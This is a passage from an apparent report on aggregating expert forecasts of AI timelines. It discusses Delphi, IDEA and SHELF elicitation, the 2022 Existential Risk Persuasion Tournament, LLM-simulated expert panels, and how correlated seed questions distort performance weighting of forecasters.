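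Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at RAND in the 1950s. In an early experiment, published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American munitions output by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and after five questionnaires they ranged from 167 to 360. Nobody knows the right number, so the experiment showed that the method could produce agreement but not that the agreed answer was accurate. In 1964 Helmer and Theodore Gordon used Delphi panels to forecast developments in science and technology, including automation. The panelists estimated dates, much as AI experts do in surveys now.

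Some Delphi organisers don't seek agreement. *The art in policy Delphi practice*, a review of more than a hundred exercises, describes the policy Delphi, a variant from 1970 that organisers use to gather the ideas of different interest groups.

A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026). The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts so much earlier between August and November 2026 that a panel that started in August could have finished with outdated answers. An Ipsos team (Clemence, Lopez and Kininmonth, 2026) began work on a Delphi study of AI and skills for the UK government in November 2023, and the government published the report in January 2026.

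### Why agreement can grow without accuracy

In 1999 the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments comparing Delphi with other ways of using a group. Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of independent answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Compared with ordinary meetings, they were more accurate in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. Most of these experiments used students who answered general-knowledge questions or made short-term forecasts, so they are weak evidence about specialists who disagree by decades.

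In the mid-1970s, Harold Sackman, a researcher at RAND, argued that Delphi studies fell short of the normal standards for questionnaires, chose their experts loosely, and pushed panels towards a consensus that nobody had to defend, since the answers were anonymous. The last criticism is the most relevant here, because experts can move towards the group for reasons unrelated to evidence.

This can mislead. In the fictional panel, A, B and C gave an 80%, 20% and 1% chance of arrival by 2030. Suppose each of them sees the average, 33.7%, and moves halfway towards it. They now say 56.8%, 26.8% and 17.3%, so the combined forecast is still 33.7%. The experts' average Brier score improves from 0.553 to 0.468 if AI arrives by 2030, and from 0.227 to 0.142 if it doesn't, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

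The combined forecast improves only if the experts who are wrong move further than those who are right. If A stays at 80% while B and C move halfway to the average, the pool rises to 41.4%. This is an improvement only if A has good reasons for staying at 80% and isn't just being stubborn.

The combined distribution also narrows when experts' estimates converge. In a fictional example, expert D spreads probability evenly from 2027 to 2031, and expert E does the same from 2040 to 2080. If each expert shifts their whole range halfway towards the group's mean date, the standard deviation of their linear pool falls from 17.5 to 11.3 years. D's new range runs from late 2034 to late 2038, years that both experts had originally ruled out.

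For these reasons, the facilitator's feedback matters. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some participants only statistics about the group's answers and others the reasons behind them. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often, but their changes tended to improve accuracy. In their 2018 paper *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues likewise conclude from later work that Delphi rounds can improve accuracy but don't guarantee it, and that feedback should include the experts' reasoning.

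### IDEA: two estimates with a discussion in between

Written summaries are a poor way to clear up misunderstandings. Hanea and colleagues mention a European plant-health study that tried to collect probability distributions by Delphi and ran into long delays, possibly because the experts couldn't talk to each other or to the facilitator.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a conversation among the experts. Each expert first researches the question and answers alone. The facilitator then shows everyone the group's answers and leads a discussion, online or in person, where the experts compare evidence and check that they are using words the same way. Each expert then gives a second, anonymous estimate, which doesn't have to agree with the others, and the analyst combines these mathematically, with equal or performance weights. The Great Barrier Reef study in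 the previous section followed this pattern.

For yes-or-no events, experts give a lower bound and an upper bound before their best estimate, so that the best estimate doesn't anchor the bounds.

Hanea's team tested IDEA in a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence agencies' research arm began in 2011. Over four years, 150 participants, mostly in groups of about ten, answered some of 155 questions, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. Most participants' Brier scores improved after the discussion, and their ranges narrowed.

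This is encouraging, but the design leaves two other explanations open. No control group answered twice without a discussion, so a second look at the question may have been enough to improve the answers, as Hanea and colleagues acknowledge. The study also compared each participant's own score before and after the discussion, and those scores improve when people just move towards the group's average. A better test would compare the scores of the group's average answer before and after.

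The trial also recorded what people did on the website. Those who posted more comments, and shared and read more material, scored better. This may show that discussion works, or that diligent people both join in and forecast well. Activity had no clear relation to how narrow people's ranges were. Hanea's team therefore suspects that participants grew more confident because they saw other people's ranges, not because of anything they learned in the discussion.

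Among participants who answered at least 20 questions, confidence did not correlate significantly with accuracy. So if a panel of AI experts narrows its ranges after a second round, planners can't take this as a sign that the experts know more.

Discussion can be combined with performance weighting. In 2013–14 Hanea's team put the previous year's best forecasters into one group and weighted their post-discussion answers using the Classical Model. The weighted forecasts were slightly better than the equally weighted ones, but the difference wasn't significant, and the team had calculated the weights from the same questions it used for the comparison.

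### SHELF: one distribution for an impartial observer

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), the group has to produce one distribution. After the facilitator trains them in probability, the experts discuss their evidence and any conflicts of interest. Each then gives a lowest and highest plausible value, a median and quartiles. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's numbers, shows all the curves to the group and asks why they differ.

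The experts then agree on a single distribution. Because people with conflicting views may never come to believe the same one, the facilitator asks what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion and seeing all the evidence. The facilitator explains what the agreed distribution implies, and the group adjusts it until it looks right.

Williams and colleagues compared SHELF with the Classical Model and equal weighting while planning a clinical trial of a test for motor neurone disease. Three neurology specialists answered ten seed questions alone, then again as a SHELF group. The Classical Model's weights for each question came from answers to the other nine.

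| Method | Squared error of the median (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Classical Model | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

SHELF scored best on the two measures that use the whole distribution, and the Classical Model had the most accurate medians. Three experts and ten questions are too few to show which method is better. The SHELF group had a second attempt at every question, with a facilitator available to explain it, whereas the other methods used the experts' first answers. Removing one seed question at a time, as Clemen did, also puts performance weighting at a disadvantage.

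One expert's answers show more clearly what discussion adds. This expert's numbers were far from the other two experts' on four of the ten questions. Those four asked for a number of patients per 100,000 people, while the other six asked for percentages. When the three met, their views on the four questions moved closer together. The Classical Model had given this expert no weight, but without those four questions the expert would have had the largest weight of the three, 45%. The expert's first answers, and so the zero weight, may have come from trouble with the scale rather than poor judgement, and a short conversation largely corrected those answers.

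SHELF also removed some disagreement that a planner might have wanted to see. For one quantity, the three experts gave very different distributions, and the linear pool was wide, with more than one peak. The group settled on a narrower distribution with a single peak. Williams and colleagues see this as an advantage, since two peaks made no medical sense for that quantity. An AI timeline could reasonably have two peaks, though, if one group of experts expects a feedback loop in AI research and the other doesn't. For such cases, Williams and colleagues suggest that a group with two prevailing hypotheses could agree on a separate distribution for each.

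### AI experts in Delphi studies

A 2025 review by Alon and colleagues found 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI from 2014 to 2024. Researchers have mostly used the method for particular sectors or policy questions. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), for example, a Delphi panel rated research topics by importance and feasibility. Only 15 of the 32 invited experts took part.

The closest large test of structured discussion on AI timelines is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 forecasters, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general. They forecast dozens of events over periods from a few years to the end of the century.

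The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers then merged these into mixed teams, and in the last stage participants read another team's arguments before giving their final forecasts. The organisers paid for accuracy and gave prizes for persuasive written explanations. For distant questions, they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

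Two questions bear on AI timelines. One asked for the chance that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists by a given year. The other asked when a single "advanced AI" system would pass four tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test and learning a difficult Atari game within 100 hours of play. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the median forecasts.

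| Forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Advanced AI, 50% quantile | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Advanced AI, 5% to 95% quantiles | 2035 to 2120 | 2029 to 2097 | 2029 to 2100 |

After four months of discussion, experts still gave Bostrom's announcement by 2050 more than twice the probability that superforecasters did. The AI expert column includes only five people for the Bostrom question and nine for the other, so the comparison between superforecasters and all experts is more reliable.

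Over the tournament, disagreement shrank among superforecasters and grew among AI experts. The standard deviation of median dates for advanced AI fell by 38% among superforecasters and rose by 35% among AI experts. On the Bostrom question, it fell by 42% among superforecasters and tripled among AI experts. There were so few AI experts that one person's change of mind could account for much of the increase in their group. The superforecasters converged with each other, as a Delphi facilitator would hope, but stayed far from the experts.

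A survey after the tournament suggests that many forecasts were shaky even after four months of work. The median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. AI experts gave 15% and 5%. The chance by 2100 should be at least as high as the chance by 2070, because the longer period includes the shorter one.

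### Why so few people changed their minds

The gap was even wider on the dangers of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the organisers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), write that this result would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence as Bayesians, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk that an outcome will embarrass them. As support, they note that those most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried the others were.

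Participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for a teammate's reply and forgetting the question by then. That participant also described teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and notes that looked hastily written. Another doubted that comment threads could handle such complex subjects and had wanted to set up calls. One commenter cited dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, which would have left some mixed teams with few experts to persuade anyone.

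These complaints are plausible, and a better format might have moved some people. But the format doesn't explain where the disagreement lay. The forecasters most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators. If slow replies and hasty notes had been the main obstacle, there should have been just as much unresolved disagreement about the near future. Their quarrel was about what near-term progress would lead to. (The institute has since scored the short-term forecasts that have resolved, and the next section covers the results.)

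The teams' written arguments support the same conclusion. Those who expected AI sooner cited impressive recent progress and the possibility that scaling laws, the regular gains from larger models and more data, would continue. Those who expected it later replied that this put too much weight on the recent past, that scaling might stop working, or that the last steps might be the hardest. The two groups disagreed about which evidence matters, and few of their arguments contained a fact that the other side had overlooked.

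The gap between superforecasters and experts looks much smaller four years later. In spring 2026, the median AGI dates of LEAP's two groups were three years apart. The comparison is loose because the panels, the experts' backgrounds and the definitions all differ from those of 2022. Still, it suggests that visible AI progress since then may have done more to bring the groups together than the four months of discussion did.

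### Language models as the panel

Because human panels are slow and expensive, several researchers have replaced the experts with language models. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) proposes a Delphi study of generative AI using model-generated text, to make long-range forecasting less dependent on access to experts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a panel of 50 simulated experts with 40 job descriptions among them, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst, all run on the same small OpenAI model.

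In a February 2026 study, Lorenz and Fritz put more effort into checking whether such a panel can be trusted. Their method, Scalable Delphi, uses five simulated experts with different backgrounds and another instance of the model as the facilitator. They designed it for risks whose true probability nobody can observe, so they couldn't check its estimates against the true values. Instead, they looked for tests that any reliable method should pass.

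The researchers first tested the panels on questions with known answers. Each panel saw how well various AI agents had done on a cybersecurity benchmark and estimated the success rate of one agent whose result the researchers had held back. On three benchmarks, the estimates of panels using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. They were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 points for guessing the other agents' average.

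Lorenz and Fritz then tested whether the estimates depended on evidence. When they hid the agent and benchmark names, the correlation fell to −0.22 on one benchmark and −0.40 on another. Restoring the agents' names produced most of the improvement, so the panels relied heavily on the models' prior information about those agents.

These two tests don't show what Delphi rounds add, because the simulated experts answered only once. The comparison with human experts used two rounds. In one study, two human panels estimated the chance that criminals could develop malware with an AI model's help, and their estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1's panel differed from the first human panel by 5.0 points, and Opus 4.1's by 12.8.

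In a study of ransomware, simulated experts with different backgrounds but the same underlying model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and by 0.5 after seeing the feedback. The panel had almost reached a consensus, but when the same simulated expert ran on two different models, the answers still differed by 4.4 points, down from 4.8 in the first round. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round spread and the differences between models, because the final spread is too narrow. An analyst could reasonably keep the first-round answers from human panels for the same reason.

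The method did worst on questions that, like AI timelines, require extrapolating far beyond the evidence. Lorenz and Fritz reran the 2018 ice-sheet study, which asked for contributions to sea level as far ahead as 2300. For 2050 under strong warming, both models' panels gave medians of about 65 mm, roughly half the human panel's 120 mm. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. The models' training data probably also includes much of the public debate about AI timelines, so a simulated panel would partly repeat the published forecasts that the analyst wanted to combine.

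Simulated panels may be more useful for testing a questionnaire. One ransomware question was about the amount victims pay. According to its background sheet, 30% of victims pay, and the amount paid is $550,000. In each panel, four of the five simulated experts multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000 instead of the intended $550,000. The researchers found the mistake in the models' written reasoning and reworded the question, after which GPT-5.1's panel came within 6% of the human median. A survey organiser could test a definition of AGI on several models in an afternoon and find ambiguous wording before any expert sees it.

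### When rounds would bring AI timelines closer

Suppose one expert gives an 80% chance of AGI by 2040 and another gives 20%. Discussion could have very different effects, depending on how they reached those numbers.

In one case, two experts start from even odds that AGI arrives by 2040, and each has seen a result the other hasn't. The first expert's result is four times as likely if AGI arrives by 2040, and the second's, which is independent, is four times as likely if it doesn't. Once they share these results, the two cancel out and both experts should say 50%.

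In the other case, both experts know the same facts but started from different assumptions about how AI advances. Discussion then gives neither any new evidence, so if they converge, they are only being agreeable. New evidence from outside wouldn't close the gap either if they agree on its strength, because it would multiply both their odds by the same factor and leave the ratio between those odds at 16 to one.

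Sharing evidence can also justify a forecast more confident than any individual expert's, which averaging can't produce. Suppose two experts started from even odds and each holds a different, independent result that is four times as likely if AGI arrives by 2040 as if it doesn't. Each says 80%, so the linear pool, the median and the geometric mean of odds all give 80%. If the experts share their results, their odds should rise to 16 to one, or about 94%.

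How much AI experts would gain from Delphi rounds therefore depends on how much of their disagreement comes from misread questions and unshared evidence. Misreading is common, judging by how far the dates in the 2023 survey of AI researchers moved when the question was about occupations instead of tasks. A facilitator could show respondents both wordings and the gap between the answers, then ask them to reconcile the answers. LEAP's question could produce similar errors if some experts overlook its condition that AGI arrives before 2100. One extra round would probably fix many such mistakes.

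Unshared evidence is harder to judge. Most public evidence about AI reaches everyone who follows the field, but LEAP's panel includes economists and policy specialists who may not have studied METR's latest measurements. Technical staff at AI companies also see internal results that outsiders don't. A facilitator's summary could share some of this evidence, including internal results that the companies allow their staff to discuss.

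Delphi rounds can do little about disagreements like the one between Kokotajlo and Erdil over a software-only singularity, because both have argued the point at length and already know each other's case. In a Delphi study with a threshold for agreement, they might settle on a date in the 2030s that follows from neither of their theories.

Discussion between Kokotajlo and Erdil can still show which future events they predict differently. Kokotajlo expects full automation of AI research far sooner than Erdil does, so what happens inside AI companies over the next year will be evidence for one of their forecasts over the other.

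## Can short-term AI questions stand in for the missing seed questions?

Many forecasters besides Kokotajlo and Erdil will have their predictions tested in the coming year. An analyst could ask a panel for quantiles on quantities that will become public within a year or two, such as benchmark scores, time horizons and company revenues. The analyst could then score the answers as the Classical Model does and use the scores to weight the panelists' timelines.

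When a panel is divided, the weights can greatly change the combined forecast. In the fictional panel, A, B and C put the chance of arrival by 2030 at 80%, 20% and 1%. Weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.56 + 0.04 + 0.001, or about 60%. Reversing the weights gives 0.08 + 0.04 + 0.007, or about 13%. If a few questions about next year's benchmarks set the weights, they could decide whether a planner treats arrival by 2030 as likely or unlikely.

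### Who underestimated AI progress?

The oldest scored forecasts come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by September 2025. Four of these were about AI's results on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. The most surprising result was at the Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had thought this 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

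The same people were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. So the participants weren't pessimists about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate.

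Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, mostly readers of the website AI Digest, made forecasts for 2025. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The group's median forecasts were close on several benchmarks, but the group expected leading AI companies to earn about half of what the companies actually earned.

Forecasting well in 2025 didn't guarantee forecasting well in 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, published new forecasts on 14 January 2026. About a month later, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that the software engineering forecasts were much too conservative.

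The LEAP panel's forecasts became outdated just as quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* describes a survey that closed in December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. It did so by solving five of only 15 problems, so one more or one fewer would have changed its score by almost seven points.

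In the spring 2026 wave, LEAP asked what the longest time horizon of any model at an 80% success rate would be by the end of the year. METR estimates these horizons from a curve that relates a model's chance of success on a task to how long the task takes a human expert (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

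| Question | Forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 62% | 82% |
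| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems, 2026 | LEAP experts | 14% | at least 33% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

The time-horizon forecasts look much worse now. On 20 November, METR reported that public models complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time on a new, harder set of tasks, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). These figures aren't directly comparable with LEAP's question, which required 80% success, but METR has found that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates. If the 80% horizon doubled every 3.6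 months from its May level, it would have passed eight hours in October and would reach about 14 hours by the end of 2026, four times LEAP's medians. The Forecasting Research Institute had also asked about the eight-hour level, which the median superforecaster expected in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037.

Todd's October 2026 comparison found that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than AI researchers did. The public also did worse than the researchers. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

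Todd was among the forecasters who expected faster progress, but several of his forecasts were still far too slow. As a LEAP panellist, he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd chose which forecasts to revisit, so the ranking of groups is informal, but it agrees with the tournament's scores.

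The fastest published scenario had a better record. *AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. By the summer of 2026, the project judged that events had moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speed-up in AI progress caused by AI itself was five months ahead of the scenario.

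Most forecasters did get one important thing right. They expected little effect on total output and employment by now, and there has been little.

### Did the better forecasters hold different timelines?

Researchers can check whether people who do well on short-term questions tend to hold different views of the future from people who do badly, but nobody can check yet whether those who do well also have better timelines.

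Short-term questions did not stand in for seed questions in the 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of several catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Weighting participants by accuracy would have changed the group's estimates of those risks very little.

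This result is weaker than it first appears, at least for timelines. The organisers compared accuracy with beliefs about risk, and someone can expect AGI soon without expecting a catastrophe. The 38 questions also covered topics such as bioweapons, hydrogen prices and nuclear arsenals, so the overall score could easily obscure skill at judging AI in particular.

Epoch AI's comparison is more relevant. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same on the 2025 questions as those who expected them later. The second group did very slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

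Benchmark questions might fail to separate early timelines from late ones because people expect AGI late for different reasons. Some think progress on benchmarks will slow down, and others think high benchmark scores mean less than they seem to. Epoch AI cites Lifland and Erdil as an example. Erdil has publicly defended timelines of several decades, largely because he doubts that benchmarks are a good guide to what AI can do in the economy. If Lifland and Erdil gave identical forecasts for next year's FrontierMath score, they would get identical weights from it, however far apart their timelines were.

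Scores on questions about revenue or the use of AI at work should separate them better, because these measure usefulness. So far such questions have given mixed evidence. Revenue grew far faster than even the AI Digest respondents expected, and 5.7% of work tasks were done with AI's help at the end of 2025, when most LEAP forecasters had predicted 4%. But the AI Digest respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did.

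The tournament also suggests that weighting forecasters improves accuracy less than pooling their forecasts. Excluding the public sample, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. The median forecast of all participants was about one standard deviation better than a typical individual's, enough to move from the middle of the field to about the 84th percentile. Even so, the median didn't beat an algorithm that extended the current trend.

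### How many independent questions are there?

Todd blames many of the misses on one misjudgement. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last or return to the older rate, and many of Todd's forecasts assumed a rate in between. The faster trend continued and raised mathematics scores, programming scores, time horizons and revenue. Anyone who had bet on it was right about all four, but those successes are evidence of only one good judgement.

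Survey statisticians have a standard formula for this problem, which they developed for samples of people who live near each other and so tend to give similar answers. If *N* observations all have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average carries as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten seed questions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent questions. The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, but AI questions that resolve in the same year could easily be that closely related.

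The tournament's four AI questions show how much the assumed correlation between questions matters. Multiplying the probabilities that each group gave to the four outcomes yields about 0.2% for the domain experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters. This favours the experts by 65 to one if the results are independent, but by only about 2.8 to one, the typical ratio on one question, if they count as a single surprise. With a correlation of 0.5, the four questions are worth 1.6 independent ones, and the ratio is roughly 2.8 to the power of 1.6, or five to one. The experts come out ahead under all three assumptions, but an analyst who used 65 to one would give the superforecasters almost no weight.

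Dependence also distorts the Classical Model's accuracy score, which treats the seed questions as independent. If an expert's ranges are exactly right, and the errors on ten seed questions are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the chance that all ten answers fall on the same side of the expert's medians is 2/11, or 18%, compared with 0.2% for independent questions. When that happens, the accuracy score can't exceed 0.003, so the expert looks grossly incompetent.

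Calleo (2026) simulated this distortion in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. A test that should reject 5% of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them when the seed questions were closely related. Related seeds lower every expert's average score, and in a year of fast AI progress, the experts who lean towards slow progress lose the most.

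Calleo also shows that the survey formula overstates the loss from correlated seeds. The Classical Model records only which of four ranges each answer falls in, which removes some of the correlation between answers. By Calleo's formula, ten seeds with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 3.5 independent ones. Adding more such seeds helps very little, because their combined worth never rises above about 4.7 independent seeds.

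The standard software has long had a setting that reduces the effective number of seeds, but no clear rule for choosing its value. Calleo proves that the setting is a first approximation of the right correction for dependence. The analyst divides each expert's mismatch statistic by the ratio of actual to effective seeds, here 10/3.5, and then computes the accuracy score as usual.

The correction has a strange effect on the fictional experts G, H and J. G's 90% ranges contained eight of ten answers, H's contained six and J's only two.

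| Expert | Accuracy, independent seeds | Accuracy, corrected | Weight, independent seeds | Weight, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.83 | 0.96 | 80% | 45% |
| H | 0.10 | 0.54 | 20% | 51% |
| J | 0.000005 | 0.02 | 0.0015% | 3.5% |

H now has more weight than G because H's narrower ranges outweigh G's better hit rate. Ten related questions give less evidence about who is accurate, so the corrected accuracy scores are closer together and the information scores count for more. If the seeds gave no evidence about accuracy at all, every accuracy score would be 1, and J, the most overconfident of the three, would get half the weight. An analyst with few effective seeds would do better to set the weights equal than to apply the corrected formula mechanically.

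Real studies have this problem too, though less severely. In three social-science studies that Calleo examined, 18 to 21 seeds carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Calleo also recalculated the weights in 45 published studies as if the true number of independent seeds were 20% to 50% lower than the analysts had assumed. This moved more than 5% of the weight from some experts to others in 29% to 44% of the studies. The effect on individual experts depended on the assumed pattern of correlation. The data alone can't settle that pattern, because all the experts are judged against the same outcomes, so a shared surprise is hard to tell from a shared mistake.

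Analysts can reduce the correlation by choosing more varied questions. The number of gas turbines that data centres order, the wording of a new law and the share of workers who use AI daily probably depend less on one another than three benchmark scores do. But more varied questions are also less relevant, since a good forecaster of legislation isn't necessarily a good judge of whether AI can do everyone's job. Spreading the questions over several years also helps, but less than it would if the years were independent, because the same faster trend surprised forecasters in both 2025 and 2026.

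### From months to decades

Even a large set of independent questions would test people only on the near future, and a LEAP expert's median date for AGI is 24 years away. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains why past long-range forecasts are of little help. Most have no baseline to show how hard the question was, and most were made by people with little reason to be accurate. Few studies allow firm conclusions about what made some forecasts better than others.

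A rare exception is a set of forecasts that psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997 and could finally score in 2022. Participants estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*). The 1997 group also judged whether 40 borders would change or regions secede.

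On nuclear weapons, specialists beat other educated forecasters at every time horizon. Their average Brier score was 0.034, against 0.057 for the others (lower is better). When forecasters gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, specialists were wrong 23% of the time and the others 45%. On borders, specialists had no advantage, with an average score of 0.097 against 0.092, and both groups' errors grew with the time horizon about two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

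This is somewhat encouraging for the use of short-term tests. When specialists' knowledge helped them forecast the next five years, it also helped them forecast the next 25. But knowledge of one subject didn't carry over to the other, and Tetlock's team deliberately chose events that change slowly. Few countries acquire nuclear weapons in any decade, so the near and far future look much alike, whereas AI has lately changed faster than almost anybody expected.

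The study has other weaknesses, which its authors acknowledge. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The answer scale had steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of all answers were zero.

Participants also tended to raise their estimates too little as the period grew longer. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance in five years, and thinks the risk stays constant, should give it 1 − 0.8², or 36%, in ten years and 67% in 25. Most people whose five-year estimate was at least 10% gave lower long-term estimates than a constant risk would imply, though nuclear specialists came closest. An accurate short-term forecast can therefore still lead to a poor long-term one if the forecaster extends it badly.

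One question in the 1997 survey resembles the problem of AI timelines. Participants estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat.

| Period from 1997 | Nuclear specialists | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists have the better record, since no such attack happened in the first 25 years. But their forecasts for 2047 and 2097 barely differ from everyone else's, so giving them more weight would make almost no difference. Long-range AI forecasts do differ, but the tournament found no link between short-term accuracy and long-term beliefs that an analyst could use to choose between them.

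The nuclear example also shows how a single rare event can reverse a ranking. Tetlock's team recalculated the scores for an imaginary history in which a nuclear war broke out between 1997 and 2007. The specialists' average Brier score rose to 0.85 and the others' to 0.73, so the specialists, who had been the best forecasters of ordinary events, became the worst. The early arrival of transformative AI could likewise reverse the ranking of forecasters who earned their weights in uneventful years.

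Tetlock's team also found that the best way to pool forecasts depended on the time range. For 5 and 10 years, the best method was an algorithm that uses how far forecasters depart from an event's historical frequency to estimate how much separate information they hold. For 25 years, a plain average did slightly better. The team's explanation is that specialised knowledge helps at shorter ranges, while at 25 years the differences between forecasters may be mostly noise, which averaging cancels. The algorithm would have no starting point for transformative AI, which has no historical frequency.

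AI forecasting systems offer another way to study how forecasting skill carries over. Wilson's comparison with Metaculus professionals found that these systems now roughly match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions that resolve within months. Just over a year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the best team of bots had trailed the professionals by 20 points per question. Because anyone can cheaply put thousands of questions to these systems, researchers can study where they stop forecasting well.

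Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. The researchers think the systems have improved since, but still trail the best human forecasters on such questions.

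Many AI timelines are conditional forecasts, including those of the AI Futures Project and LEAP. A further difficulty, Alexander points out, is that a forecast of what will follow if an event happens isn't the same as a forecast of what the event would cause. For example, AI may have advanced less alarmingly in worlds without a slowdown, so the date people expect in those worlds could be later than the date that would result if governments simply chose not to intervene. To measure how much skill forecasters lose on each kind of question, the institute is using a computer strategy game, because researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and play on.

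Both human and AI forecasters seem to be worse at predicting AI than other subjects. Alexander writes that the top forecasters of both kinds have underestimated AI's progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and OpenAI's agents solved one in September. Some experts see no particular problem with forecasts of AI. One miss at 5% proves little, and because the misses share a cause, even many of them are weaker evidence of bad forecasting than they appear.

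### Early forecasts can fail first

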